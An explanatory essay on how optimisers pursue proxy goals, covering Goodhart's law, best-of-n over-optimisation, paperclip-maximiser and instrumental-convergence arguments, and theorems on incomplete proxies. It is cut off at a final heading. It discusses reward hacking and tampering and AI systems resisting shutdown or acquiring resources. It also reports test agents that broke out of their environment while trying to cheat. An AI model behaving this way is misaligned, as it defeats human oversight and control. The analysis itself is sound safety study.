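# How optimisers pursue proxy goals without limit, and what can stop them

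## What it means to optimise a proxy and never settle

An optimiser is any process that searches among options for one that scores well on some measure. Examples include a hospital manager trying to cut waiting times, a breeder who keeps only the heaviest pigs, and a computer program that adjusts a neural network to raise its score. The measure is rarely the thing people care about. A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics but counts exam marks. A chatbot's developer wants helpful answers but counts the ratings that people, or software trained to imitate people, give them. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The proxy objective, or surrogate, is the measurable stand-in that the optimiser pursues.

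Proxies work tolerably well as long as optimisation pressure is low. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. If word count is the proxy for essay quality, choosing the longer of two essays applies very little pressure, and choosing the longest of ten thousand applies a lot. Machine learning researchers measure pressure by the number of candidates sampled, the number of training steps, or KL divergence, which measures how far a trained system's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point.

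People often make three claims about proxies together, but each needs different evidence. The first is that the optimiser found a way to score well that its designers did not intend, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The second is that true value fell while the proxy score was still rising; the range of optimisation pressure in which this happens is called over-optimisation. The third is runaway pursuit, in which the optimiser never stops or turns to something else, whatever level it reaches. A system can over-optimise and then stop, and another could pursue a harmless proxy forever.

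### Goodhart's law

The problem with proxies is usually named after Charles Goodhart. Around 1970, as an economist at the Bank of England, he helped estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used his work as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, puts much of the blame on the change of regime itself. Banks now competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the old relationship implied, while a narrower measure remained predictable.

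Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad. Between 1972 and 1974, such estimates went wrong in most developed countries, and they almost always failed worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a rule, which he calls a "jocular footnote", that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. He presented the paper at a July 1975 conference in Sydney hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

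Most people know the law in a later wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), she wrote about the auditing of British universities and the "runaway character" of assessment. Both wordings of the law mean only that the measure no longer gives much information about the thing it used to track. They leave open whether that thing also gets worse and whether the pursuit of the measure ever ends.

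### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. In its model, a regulator has a true goal G but cannot observe G well enough to act on it, and so acts on a metric M. The regulator permits only states of the world in which M is at or above a threshold, and applies more optimisation pressure by raising that threshold.

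In the regressional case, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high M therefore selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise, so the winner is predictably worse than its score. Basketball coaches who recruited purely by height would have this problem, because height helps but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. If the goal and the noise are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The gap between score and worth grows as scores rise, but the higher-scoring option is still worth more on average, so this simple kind of regressional error never produces over-optimisation.

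Anyone who knows how the noise is distributed can also correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a metric that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability, while the goal itself varies only by about 1. A Bayesian estimate, which weighs each reading against what was plausible beforehand, removes nearly all of that error. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the calculation is often intractable in the cases of most interest, and that its answer deserves trust only if the real world is among the possibilities the estimator considered.

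Extremal failure is harder to anticipate. It occurs when the highest scores lie in a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The link between measured wind and storm damage, learned in ordinary weather, then fails in the high winds where it matters. The same thing happens when someone fits a simple curve to data from a narrow range and then selects for values far outside it, where the terms left out of the curve start to dominate. Demski and Garrabrant point out that weak optimisation may not reveal the break because it never reaches that region.

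Causal failure happens when an optimiser acts on a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one does not cause rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests answer length as a possible example in language models, since informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer does not make it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this failure can happen even when the optimiser has its facts right. A builder with an accurate model of local wind speeds can make it inaccurate by putting up so many windmills that they slow the wind. In an extreme version, the optimiser sets the metric directly, like a teacher who alters grades. The counterpart in AI is reward tampering, in which a system changes its reward signal, or the inputs to that signal, instead of doing the task.

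The adversarial mechanism involves a second agent with goals of its own. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, which led to more cobras than before. Even without a bounty, an agent who knows which metric the regulator will use can arrange matters so that the states that score well on it also suit the agent. The adversary doesn't have to exist beforehand either, because according to Demski and Garrabrant, a search through a large and rich enough space of options is bound to include some that behave like adversaries.

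They argue that, as optimisation power increases, the four types appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A system that behaves well under light optimisation pressure may therefore still fail under stronger pressure.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this grouping, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional case does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force. A noisy but unbiased exam is a disappointing guide to the very best students, but choosing by it is still better than choosing at random. The cobra bounty, by contrast, left everyone worse off than no bounty at all.

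### A worked example

A very small example can show over-optimisation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a text generator that responds to a certain prompt with one of three outputs, A, B or C. It produces A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. The true value of an output is the probability that a user would find it acceptable, which is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to a spurious feature that is strong in C. The proxy scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

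This proxy looks excellent on the generator's ordinary output, where its correlation with true value is about 0.88, because C is rare and the proxy correctly ranks A above B. Its one error is that it ranks C, the worst output, slightly above A.

Gans uses the example to study reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a reward model on human or machine preferences to score outputs, then shifts a language model towards outputs that score highly. With no optimisation, the expected true value is 0.743. As optimisation for the reward increases without limit, the expected true value falls to 0.4, because the generator ends up producing only C.

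A simpler way of optimising shows what happens in between. In best-of-n sampling, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also studies, the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No retraining takes place, and n is the pressure. The system keeps C if C appears even once in the n draws. It keeps B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The chance that C never appears is 0.98ⁿ, so the system keeps A with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Weighting each output by its value gives

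expected true value = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

expected proxy score = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ

| Draws (n) | Keeps A | Keeps B | Keeps C | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

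The proxy score always rises with n, because both terms subtracted from 0.64 shrink. True value rises at first because each extra draw roughly halves B's chance of surviving. By the fourth draw B is nearly eliminated. After that, extra draws mostly give C more chances to appear, and true value falls. At 19 draws it drops below 0.743, so the user would have done better with no selection. Between n = 4 and n = 100, the proxy score rises by 0.024 while true value falls by 0.378.

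*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where true value peaks the "hacking threshold". In this example, it is n = 4. The paper also lists three other patterns for true value as optimisation pressure grows. It may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on which outputs the proxy ranks highest. Here the whole decline is due to C, which the generator produces one time in fifty. Without C, and with A and B equally likely, true value would keep climbing towards 0.9 as n grows.

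### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Anyone looking only at the proxy column of that table would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop at four draws. To notice when further draws start making the results worse, somebody has to check at least some of the kept outputs against the true objective. "Unsupervised" optimisation can mean that nobody does this. The regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's model is in that position, acting on the metric because it has no direct access to the goal.

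In machine learning, "unsupervised" has an older and narrower meaning, which is learning without labels. A supervised system learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog". An unsupervised system learns from unlabelled data, as when a program groups a shop's customers by how similar their purchases are.

The two meanings are independent. A company may use a hundred thousand human judgements to build a reward model, then train a chatbot against that model for weeks without anyone reading the results. That process has plenty of labels but no oversight. The shop's program has no labels, but a manager may review every group it proposes before acting on any of them. Missing labels matter to over-optimisation mainly because without them there is often only a proxy to check against.

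### Three meanings of "never settles"

The three-output example does settle. As n grows, the system chooses C more reliably and the proxy score approaches its ceiling of 0.64. Someone might still say that the process "did not know when to stop", meaning that it settled beyond the point where true value peaked. Training that converges in the wrong place also reaches a bad equilibrium, a state that the optimiser does not tend to leave. To show this, an experimenter needs curves for both the proxy and true value, and the true-value curve has to turn down.

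A goal can also have a ceiling while the effort spent on reaching it does not. Suppose a machine's only aim is that a certain tank be full at noon, and it scores 1 if the tank is full and 0 if it is not. The chance that an undetected fault will leave the tank short starts at 10%, and each inspection, with any repair that follows, halves it. After ten inspections the chance is about 0.01%. Each further inspection would still help a little, so if inspections carry no penalty, the machine always has a reason to make one more. If each inspection instead subtracts 0.001 from the score, the machine stops after six.

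The goal itself may also have no maximum. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a goal lacks a satiation point, a level above which more is worth nothing or is harmful. But whether an optimiser stops depends on what one more step adds, compared with everything it counts as a loss, and not only on whether its goal has a satiation point. If the first unit of some good is worth 1, the second a half, the third a third, and so on, the total grows without limit. Yet an optimiser that loses 0.01 for each unit it makes stops at about a hundred, because the next unit would add less than it takes away. The tank machine with free inspections carries on indefinitely, even though its goal can never be worth more than 1.

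## Arguments that a goal-seeker has no reason to stop

The paperclip maximiser became famous through a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argues that it need not want anything people want. It might gladly serve humanity, or it might care only about something as arbitrary as paperclips. He describes a scenario in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

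A goal with no maximum produces this outcome only if the machine can defeat anyone who tries to stop it and counts nothing as a loss except paperclips it could have made.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would keep even a silly goal, such as making paperclips, because it would judge every option, including changing itself, by the goal it has now. If it stopped caring about paperclips, fewer paperclips would exist, so it would rate that change poorly. He offers this as reassurance, because the same reasoning would keep a friendly machine friendly, and he thinks this is a good reason to build superintelligence with an explicit top goal. He adds that the reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal.

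### When waiting is always better

The paperclip machine makes paperclips, but some open-ended goals leave a careful optimiser with nothing. The philosopher John Pollock described one in a 1983 paper, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, so an owner who keeps waiting for it to get better never drinks it.

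Suppose a bottle of wine gives t units of pleasure if its owner drinks it on day t. Each evening the owner compares drinking now, worth t, with drinking tomorrow, worth t + 1, and waits. Each comparison is correct, yet the owner never drinks and gets no pleasure, which is worse than drinking on the first day. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes a moral version, in which an agent can do a certain amount of good now and none afterwards, or wait for the chance to do more. An agent that always takes the better option waits forever and does no good.

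An agent may have no best choice even when its payoff is capped. In *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, an immortal agent names any number r greater than zero and receives 1 − r units of utility. The payoff can never exceed 1, but naming r/2 always yields more than naming r, so no choice is best. The agent is also compensated for any utility it loses in choosing, such as through the time spent specifying a very small number. Without that compensation, naming a smaller number would eventually lose the agent more utility than it gained.

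The ceiling does reduce how much an agent loses by stopping. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes someone whom God lets choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a life rises with its length towards a limit, a very large number of years comes close to the best possible result, but no number does if value rises in proportion to length.

Philosophers disagree about what it is rational to do when a better option always exists. According to Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing*, Roy Sorensen holds that every choice is then irrational, while Pollock and several others think an agent can rationally pick some arbitrarily high option. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that the problem is also common outside puzzles. In his example, an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach.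 Going to the second office and then recharging the battery is better than only going to the first, but going to the first and then recharging is better still. Because a planner can nearly always add something useful to a plan, there is usually no best plan, and Pollock calls it absurd to conclude that the robot should adopt none.

He proposes that an agent compare its whole set of adopted plans with what that set would become after a change, and make the change if the result is better. This gets the robot moving. But the owner would never drink the wine if they reconsidered every evening, because postponing it by a day would always count as an improvement.

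The owner has no way to commit to a decision. Arntzenius and colleagues show why this matters with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple. She does well if she can bind herself at the start to stopping after a million pieces. If she merely plans to stop there, she will still have a good reason to take the next piece. If she is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. An optimiser that carries out a fixed plan can therefore stop where one with the same goal that decides afresh at every step would continue.

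### A goal that can be met

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine may keep working even if it is asked for a limited number of paperclips. If it must make at least one million, it can make extra in case it has miscounted. If it must make exactly one million, it can recount them. Its sensors may be faulty, or some of the paperclips may be too badly bent to qualify, and a reasonable machine never gives such possibilities a probability of exactly zero.

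Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. Let p(n) be the probability of success after n rounds of checking and repair, and let c be what each round costs in the machine's own terms. Then

expected utility after n rounds = p(n) − c × n

and another round is worthwhile whenever p(n + 1) − p(n) is greater than c. If c is zero, the machine is in the same position as the tank machine with free inspections, and always has a reason to check again.

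If each check carries a fixed penalty c, however small, only a limited number of checks are worthwhile. All the checks together can add at most 1 − p(0), where p(0) is how sure the machine is at the start, so a plan with more than (1 − p(0))/c checks is sure to lose more than it gains. For a machine that starts out 99% sure and loses a millionth of a unit per check, that limit is 10,000. If each check halves the remaining doubt, the machine stops after 13. Making the penalty a million times smaller raises that number only to 33, whereas with no penalty the machine would always gain from another check.

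A drawback of counting again affects the machine's decision only if it affects the machine's goal. Its owner's electricity bill has no effect on the calculation unless a designer has included it or a high bill would lead the owner to interfere. Sometimes the drawback follows from the goal itself. If every recount carries a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a paperclip, then once the remaining doubt is small enough, another count does more harm than good, although the machine may still have a reason to look for a gentler way of counting. Computer arithmetic would also remove the machine's reason to continue, though it would not supply a reason to stop. After the doubt has halved about fifty times, a standard 64-bit number rounds the probability of success to exactly 1, and the program becomes indifferent between counting again and doing nothing.

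### Why limited goals can call for unlimited means

A machine that recounts paperclips in a locked room does little harm, but it could do more if other actions would make its count more reliable. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something specifically counteracts them.

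Each drive arises because it would raise the chance of success. More computing power helps a system search for mistakes, and spare materials allow repairs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates self-protection with a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory. The idea that different final goals require the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence.

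This also affects whether anyone else can stop the paperclip machine. People might switch it off before it has finished counting, or later take a few paperclips and leave it with 999,998. Either possibility lowers its chance of success. If resisting has no downside for the machine, it has a reason to resist, even though its goal is still modest.

### Agents that accept good enough

A satisficer, which accepts any option above a set threshold, looks like a way out. It could count the paperclips twice, reach 99% confidence and leave the matter there. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that such an agent might instead turn itself into a maximiser. For any utility function U,

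expected U if a maximiser of U acts ≥ expected U if a satisficer of U acts

because a maximiser takes the best available option at every decision and a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers. Otherwise, if the satisficer can reach its threshold at all, a maximiser with the same goal can reach it too. For an agent able to rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may also be simpler than working out a detailed plan.

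Armstrong's title claims more than this reasoning supports. The threshold makes both the transformation and counting twice acceptable, and the rule favours neither. The agent's choice depends on which acceptable option it finds first, or on how it breaks ties. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar gap in a puzzle about postponed good. A satisficing rule permits the agent to act once the amount is large enough, but it also permits another delay at every step, since a larger amount will be available later. The encyclopedia suggests judging whole strategies, because "never act" is plainly not good enough.

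Tucker distinguishes two easily confused ways of settling for less than the best. A satisficer aims only at a certain amount of some good. A "motivated submaximizer" wants as much as possible but accepts less for another reason, such as a duty to family or respect for someone's rights. The paperclip machine that stops after 13 checks is a submaximiser, because it still ranks a higher probability of success above a lower one but stops because checking takes resources. Tucker finds that philosophers have good arguments for this kind of settling, but so far none for or against satisficing in the strict sense.

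### Would a real system reason like this?

All of these arguments concern an agent with a known goal and a consistent way of pursuing it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that their proponents infer too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge. Goal realization is the claim that things like power would help with a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would seek such things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In the formula above, those values would make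 c large.

Thorstad finds the same gap in formal work. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise the sum of their values. The agent has no reason to avoid draining a region to which it is indifferent. Thorstad treats this as a result about trade-offs between values, and says that if it did support the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, it would do so without relying on instrumental convergence.

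Thorstad also objects that these models assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. He adds that they assume very little about the agent's designers, even though designers use judgement. And since existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, he thinks nobody can take for granted that a superintelligence would fail to understand that disempowering humanity is wrong.

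Defenders reply that the paperclip machine could understand exactly why people object on moral grounds and still give their objections no weight. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says that it needs an argument. Part of that argument is that designers can only reward what they can specify or measure, so their mistakes will tend to leave out downsides that nobody thought to list, and the optimiser will give those downsides no weight. This makes it more plausible that further effort has no downside for the optimiser than it would be if designers picked goals at random, but it does not show that the missing downsides are serious enough to cause a catastrophe.

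An incident in OpenAI's tests of AI agents provides some evidence about goal pursuit. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve legitimately, and hundreds of agents broke out of their test environment while looking for ways to cheat. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the incident in August 2026. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, said the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful in general, not for any particular step in the cheating. That fits Omohundro's prediction about resources, but it does not show whether the agents would have kept gathering resources after solving the tasks.

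In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist disputes an earlier step, the assumption in much writing on AI risk that a system will have a single final goal that directs all its abilities and that no amount of thinking changes. Humans are intelligent but don't work this way. They reconsider what they want, and some are happy to let their values drift. If advanced AI resembles humans in this respect, it may stop wanting to make paperclips.

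Bostrom's 2003 argument does not rule this out, since it applies only to systems that already have a definite top goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similarly conditional result in 2009 for the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself, including its utility function, only after proving that the change is useful by the standards of its current utility function. The best reply to nostalgebraist is that people may build fixed-goal systems deliberately, as Bostrom recommended for safety. Changeable goals also don't guarantee good behaviour, since a system that drops one proxy may take up another, and may already have done plenty of damage pursuing the first.

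Alexander Turner questions whether training gives a system the goal that its designers reward. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations came before a high reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the resulting system need not pursue reward. A robot rewarded whenever a camera detects a clean floor might pursue clean floors, high camera readings, or something else that merely accompanied both during training. Thorstad draws a related distinction between what training rewards and what a system learns to optimise internally, and notes that some philosophers doubt that it must learn to optimise anything.

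A reward with no upper limit is therefore poor evidence that the trained system has a goal with no upper limit. But Turner leaves open that a system could learn to seek reward, and one that understood how its reward worked might do well in training for that reason. Over-optimisation does not depend on whether the system seeks reward. The text generator in the three-output example has no goal, yet best-of-n sampling still pushes its output past the point where true value peaks. The selection procedure does the optimising, and it continues for as long as someone runs it.

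### What argument alone can establish

Thought experiments can refute a general rule with a single consistent counterexample, as the recounting machine does for the rule that a limited goal guarantees an end to the effort. They can also show which assumption a conclusion depends on. Here it is nearly always the assumption that taking one more step involves nothing the optimiser counts as a loss. Thought experiments can't show how often real systems satisfy that assumption. For a particular system, someone would have to find out whether it has a stable goal at all, what it counts as a loss, and whether it can commit itself to a stopping point.

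## Theorems about what a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of what happens to the things a proxy leaves out when a powerful optimiser pursues the things it includes.

The model describes the world as a list of numbers s, one for each feature that people care about. Every feature i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take. A cost function C limits which combinations can exist, so that a state is possible only if

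C(s) ≤ 0, and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every feature i.

Raising any feature adds to the cost. Once the budget runs out, one feature can rise only if another falls. True value rises with every feature. The proxy includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. The optimiser may take any route through the possible states, as long as its proxy score approaches the highest possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. User attention and interface space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle for a proxy made of revenue and engagement.

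Suppose every floor is 0 and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total true value of 18. The optimiser raises revenue and engagement together, first with spare resources and then by taking equally from the other two. True value climbs to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0.

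### Why the missing features fall to their floors

This outcome doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the optimiser settled in a state where diversity was still above its floor. Every feature uses some resources, so lowering diversity slightly would free some, and the optimiser could use them to increase revenue slightly. That would raise the proxy score, because the proxy does not include diversity. The optimiser would therefore not have settled there, since a higher score was available. The same reasoning applies to every other feature the proxy leaves out, so if the optimiser settles anywhere, it settles where all of them are at their floors.

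This proof depends on scarcity. If diversity used no resources that could produce revenue, the optimiser would have no reason to reduce it.

The proof also doesn't use true value, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be a bad one. The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the result therefore covers a proxy that has nothing in common with the true objective except a correlation. If people care only about x and the optimiser pursues y, x falls to its minimum, however closely the two moved together beforehand. The correlation breaks because the optimiser takes resources from x to increase y.

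### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which an incomplete proxy can do any amount of damage. The condition concerns the set of states that the cost function allows, ignoring the floors, and whose true value is at least some level u. This set must be compact for every u, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

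If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any feature missing from it and any level u, however low, there is a floor for that feature low enough that true value ends up no higher than u. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this is not true.

The first half has a short proof. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. Starting from that state, the optimiser can lower a feature the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes, as long as the omitted feature's floor is low enough. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u. An optimiser whose proxy score keeps approaching the highest available must therefore eventually stay in states worth less than u.

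The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds when value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one per feature, and each further unit of a feature adds at least some fixed positive amount to the cost. The proof also requires that the value gained per unit of cost never rises as a feature grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero. Trading one feature for another may then increase value at first, but at some point it stops doing so.

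Neth gives a case where the condition fails. The cost limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimiser gives up buys a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. With a floor of 0 for x, true value ends at 10, the best possible result with that floor. With a floor of −10, it ends at 20. But whether an omission is harmless can depend entirely on which feature is missing. If the proxy were x instead, true value would end at 5 with a floor of 0 for y, and at −5 with a floor of −10.

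### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, both floors are 0, and the cost limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so the best state is an even split. Both features then equal log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is happiness alone. The optimiser pushes beauty down to 0, which still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the budget. That leaves 19 for happiness, so happiness and true value both equal log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

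The table shows one route to that state from a start at (3, 3). The optimiser first uses up the rest of the budget and then gives up beauty one unit at a time.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy score rises at every step, but each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The first adds about 0.42 to happiness, and the last adds less than 0.08.

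Starting from (3, 3), where true value is 6, people lose about 1.75. Starting from (2, 2), where it is 4, the same optimiser and proxy leave them about 0.25 better off. If the optimiser raises happiness before it changes beauty, true value rises to 6 and then falls to 4.25. So optimising a proxy can go past the point where further optimisation does harm and still leave people better off than not optimising at all.

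The gain from starting at (2, 2) depends on how low beauty can fall. If it could fall to −1, true value would end at about 3.29, and people would end up worse off from either starting point. If it could fall to −100, true value would end at about −95.7, because the optimiser would give up 100 more units of beauty for 0.07 more happiness.

Without a floor on beauty, the optimiser would never settle, because each further cut in beauty brings happiness slightly closer to log₂ 20, about 4.32, which it can never reach. The pursuit is endless even though the proxy has a ceiling, as in the puzzle where an immortal agent can always gain by naming a smaller number, but here true value falls without limit. With a floor, the optimiser stops at a bad equilibrium, (4.25, 0), because it cannot cut beauty any further.

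### How much the missing features have to matter

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies do harm. In one way it is too weak, because the happiness example satisfies it and yet people who start at (2, 2) gain. The theorem guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, and compactness does not ensure that any floor is.

In another way, the condition is too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states as before. True value is about 0.999 at the best state and 0.986 where the optimiser stops, so the proxy still leads to a worse state. But every state is now worth more than 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 contains every state the cost function allows. That set is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth adds that philosophers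 have independent reasons to avoid unbounded utilities, which cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

This objection doesn't refute the theorem. A theorem about unlimited loss has to exclude cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. But the objection does show that unlimited loss is a poor test for ordinary harm. A school that drops music and sport to raise exam marks may do real damage, even though the damage is limited.

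Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every possible state that maximises true value, at least one missing feature is above its floor. The optimiser drives all the missing features to their floors, so under this condition it never ends at a best state. The happiness example meets the condition, since beauty is at 3.32 in the best state. But missing the best state is a mild failure, and optimising from (2, 2) still increases true value.

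Actual Balance requires that some feature missing from the proxy starts above its floor, and that its fall to the floor would leave things worse than they were at the start, whatever happened to everything else. The optimiser will eventually push that feature to its floor, so true value must end below where it began. A start at (2, 2) does not meet the condition, but a start at (3, 3) does, because it is worth more than 4.25 and no state without beauty is.

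Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose the recommender system starts with all four features at 4, for a true value of 16. Actual Balance fails here because a state with no well-being could still be worth about 17.3 if the other three features shared the budget equally, and the same is true of a state with no diversity. But the proxy drives both well-being and diversity to 0, so true value still drops to 14.1.

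Both conditions require less from a notion of "true value" than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, without any meaningful measure of how much better one is than another. Compactness depends on the numerical scale used for value, as changing to a scale between 0 and 1 showed.

To support these assumptions, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would not leave everyone absent from the negotiation with nothing. For Actual Balance, he suggests that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things are usually the way they are for some reason. His example is a university department that rewards publication count. It might accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make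 up for a complete lack of significance.

That is persuasive for research, but less so for a proxy that omits something minor. Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it includes the claim that losing a certain feature would be worse than the status quo. The mathematics adds that the optimiser will remove that feature. Whether the loss would be that serious depends on the particular case, so it can't be settled by a theorem.

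Neth also measures the damage against both the best state and the starting state. Compared with the best state, pursuing the happiness proxy loses about 2.4 from any start. Finding out the true objective and pursuing it instead would be worthwhile if doing so lost less than that. Compared with the starting state, pursuing the proxy loses 1.75 from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

### What happens before the end

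These theorems describe where an optimiser ends up, but none of them gives a rate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimiser as a black box that raises the proxy score, and Neth makes no assumption about how it does so. From (3, 3), one optimiser might use the spare budget on happiness first, so that true value rises to 6.58 before it falls. Another might remove all the beauty first, so that true value drops to 3 at once and then recovers to 4.25. Both satisfy the theorems, so a designer could not use them to predict how many steps will pass before harm begins, or whether true value will rise first.

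Neth accepts this limit, citing John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but says it would be foolish to count on dying before a proxy fails. Still, people who use a proxy only for a while, or who replace it as circumstances change, may never reach the state that the theorems describe.

The model also gives the optimiser complete control over every feature. A real optimiser may not know how to raise its proxy score by sacrificing a feature the proxy omits, or may lack the power to do so, and other people may be working to protect that feature. A hospital manager who wants shorter waiting times can cut the time doctors spend with each patient, but cannot easily cut the number of parks in the city. Neth acknowledges that a lack of control might prevent the failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on that. The theorems apply most directly to an optimiser that can change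 every feature and runs long enough to exhaust its options.

### Proxies that include everything

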